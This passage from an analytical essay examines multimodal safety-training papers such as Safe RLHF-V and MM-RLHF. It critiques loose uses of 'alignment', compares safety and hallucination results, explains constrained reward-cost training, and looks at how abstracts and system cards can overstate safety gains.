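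The paper's use of "alignment" is much less consistent than its measurements. Models undergo "harmless alignment", web captions are "misaligned" with their images, search results are "well-aligned" with categories of harm, and GPT-4V's judgements show "high alignment" with people's. The paper also calls for improving the "relatively weak" alignment of image encoders. An encoder can't refuse anything, so weak alignment could mean that it matches text poorly or that it lacks safety training. The researchers then kept the encoder frozen, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the model.

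One of their experiments does connect the projector with safety. Training the projector along with the language model slightly improved results on tests with images but left results on text-only attacks almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the projector may help the model detect harmful content in pictures. The effect was small, with unsafe answers to their own 265 questions falling from three (1.13%) to zero.

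SPA-VL provides better evidence about harmful requests in general than about dangerous pictures. One of its questions, about the "most degrading and ageist way" to mark a 28th birthday, is objectionable without any image. When Ji and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on SPA-VL's questions, it gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time without the pictures and 10.8% with them. On their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the rates were 3.6% and 27.6%. They take the larger difference as evidence that their images matter more. With LLaVA-1.5, however, the increases on the two datasets were similar, at 18.8 and 21.6 points. The experiments with blank images also showed that an image can change how readily a model refuses even when it adds no danger.

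#### Separating helpfulness from safety

Unlike most preference data, BeaverTails-V records judgements of helpfulness and safety separately. Ji and colleagues used them to train a reward model, $R$, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, $C$, which gives harmful answers a score above zero. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

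In practice, they used an adjustable penalty, $\lambda$. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the model's answers are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0$, the first answer scores higher, 3 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the safer answer scores higher. Ji and colleagues capped $\lambda$ because training could collapse without a limit.

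The comparisons in the Safe RLHF-V paper show how much safety results depend on the labels. On the BeaverTails-V test, LLaVA-1.5 trained with ordinary DPO on helpfulness judgements had a safety win rate of 0.235 against the original model. Training on safety judgements instead gave a win rate of 0.793. Both versions had gone through "preference alignment" with the same formula. The Safe RLHF-V method scored lower than the safety-trained version on that test, at 0.579, but it improved both safety and helpfulness in all 15 comparisons, with average win rates of about 0.68 for safety and 0.72 for helpfulness.

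#### Harm and hallucination in the same models

MM-RLHF is useful because it measured both harm and hallucination. More than 50 annotators judged answers to about 30,000 questions, including 1,999 on safety. The annotators scored helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics separately, then ranked the answers overall, which produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

The next table gives the average rate of unsafe behavior on the developers' safety benchmark and the share of answers with a hallucination on MMHal-Bench, before and after training. All figures are percentages.

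| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Hallucination before | Hallucination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 46.6 | 38.9 | 55.21 | 55.38 |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 65.4 | 47.1 | 48.96 | 46.25 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 40.2 | 13.9 | 38.54 | 38.54 |

The largest model's unsafe behavior fell by about two-thirds, while the share of its answers with a hallucination didn't change. Other hallucination measures did improve, with its average grade on MMHal-Bench rising from 3.22 to 4.08 and the share of captions that mentioned an absent object falling from 44% to 41.67%. Safety and hallucination can therefore improve by very different amounts in the same training, so a score for one is a poor substitute for a score for the other.

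### Applying the test to system cards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish system cards or similar reports on their models' abilities and risks. Readers of these reports might wrongly assume that an alignment assessment covers images when the tests used only text. They are unlikely to think "alignment" means the distance between image and text vectors, because the surrounding discussion is usually about a model's conduct.

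Here too, "the model is well aligned" could be replaced with "the model behaved well in conversations and computer tasks without pictures". That is still a safety claim, but a narrower one. The lack of testing with pictures could matter because refusals learned from text don't always carry over to images.

A single safety score can hide differences between text and image results, even if the tests include images. After MM-RLHF training, LLaVA-OV-7B had an average unsafe rate of 13.9%, which included 10.6% on a test labelled "NSFW text" and 24.2% on one labelled "NSFW img". A system card that covered images properly would report text and image results separately and include requests that are dangerous only because of the picture.

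### Is the word to blame?

Some of the clearest exaggerations in the seven papers have nothing to do with "alignment". RLHF-V's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, but that figure covers only hallucinated objects. The rate for all types of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of about 26%. MM-RLHF's results section reports that unsafe behavior fell by "at least 50%", but the reductions for the three models were about 17%, 28% and 65%. Its abstract does attribute the 60% improvement in safety it reports specifically to the model with the 65% reduction.

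The 34.2% gain in safety reported in Safe RLHF-V's abstract is easy to misread because it is a gain in win rate. A model that wins 67% of comparisons instead of 50% has improved by 34% on that scale, but that doesn't mean it gives 34% fewer harmful answers. All three figures would be just as misleading if the papers had never used the word "alignment". They also aren't examples of safetywashing, because in each case the researchers measured the property they claim to have improved.

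*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) presents an "evidence-aware alignment" method for making answers depend on what an image shows. The word "lies" in the title sounds more like a claim about honesty than "alignment" does, because a lie normally requires an intention to deceive.

"Trustworthy" is probably the most important of these words. The RLHF-V project page lists a successor, RLAIF-V, whose title includes "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, RLAIF-V splits an answer into sentences, turns each into a question, and has another model answer it to produce a "trustworthiness score". The score therefore estimates whether each statement is true. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2024) similarly aims for better modality alignment "for improved trustworthiness". People who ask whether they can trust an assistant with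 photographs may also want to know whether it protects their privacy or helps a stalker identify them.

### Do fewer hallucinations make a model safer?

One can also reasonably argue that reducing hallucination is safety work. A model that reads "200 mg" as "500 mg" could cause an overdose, and one that reports a clear road when a cyclist is there could cause a crash, even if nobody misuses the model. If safety includes preventing accidents, a paper that makes descriptions more accurate may have improved safety without testing any harmful requests.

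This is the strongest defense of RLHF-V and similar papers, but it depends on the kind of accuracy. A model can do better on many hallucination tests by mentioning less, as the models in *Beyond Seeing* did to some extent. Leaving out a doubtful object is harmless in a holiday photo caption, but for a blind person about to cross a road, leaving out a car is much worse than inventing a bench. A claim about medicine or driving needs a test that counts the mistakes that matter there, such as wrong doses and missed pedestrians.

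The argument also applies better to accidents than to misuse. Someone who photographs a rifle and asks how to fire it into a crowd gets more effective help from a model that identifies the rifle correctly. Accuracy can help a model refuse, but only if the model has also learned to refuse such requests.

*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to connect the two. It starts from the problem that models often disregard the image, so it removes the image from each training example, has the model answer from the text alone, and treats this "blind" answer as inferior. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the ordinary rejected answer and $y_b$ the blind one, the loss for one example is

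$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y_b)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each answer. The second term rewards the model for preferring an answer that someone could give only after seeing the image. For the question about configuring attachments to shoot a group of people from a long distance, a model that can't see whether the picture shows a camera or a rifle may well give the wrong answer.

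But the method assumes that the blind answer is worse. If the written request already reveals the danger, the blind answer may be a good refusal, and the second term would still push the model away from it. Using the image is therefore likely to be most strongly linked to avoiding harm when the danger is visible only in the image.
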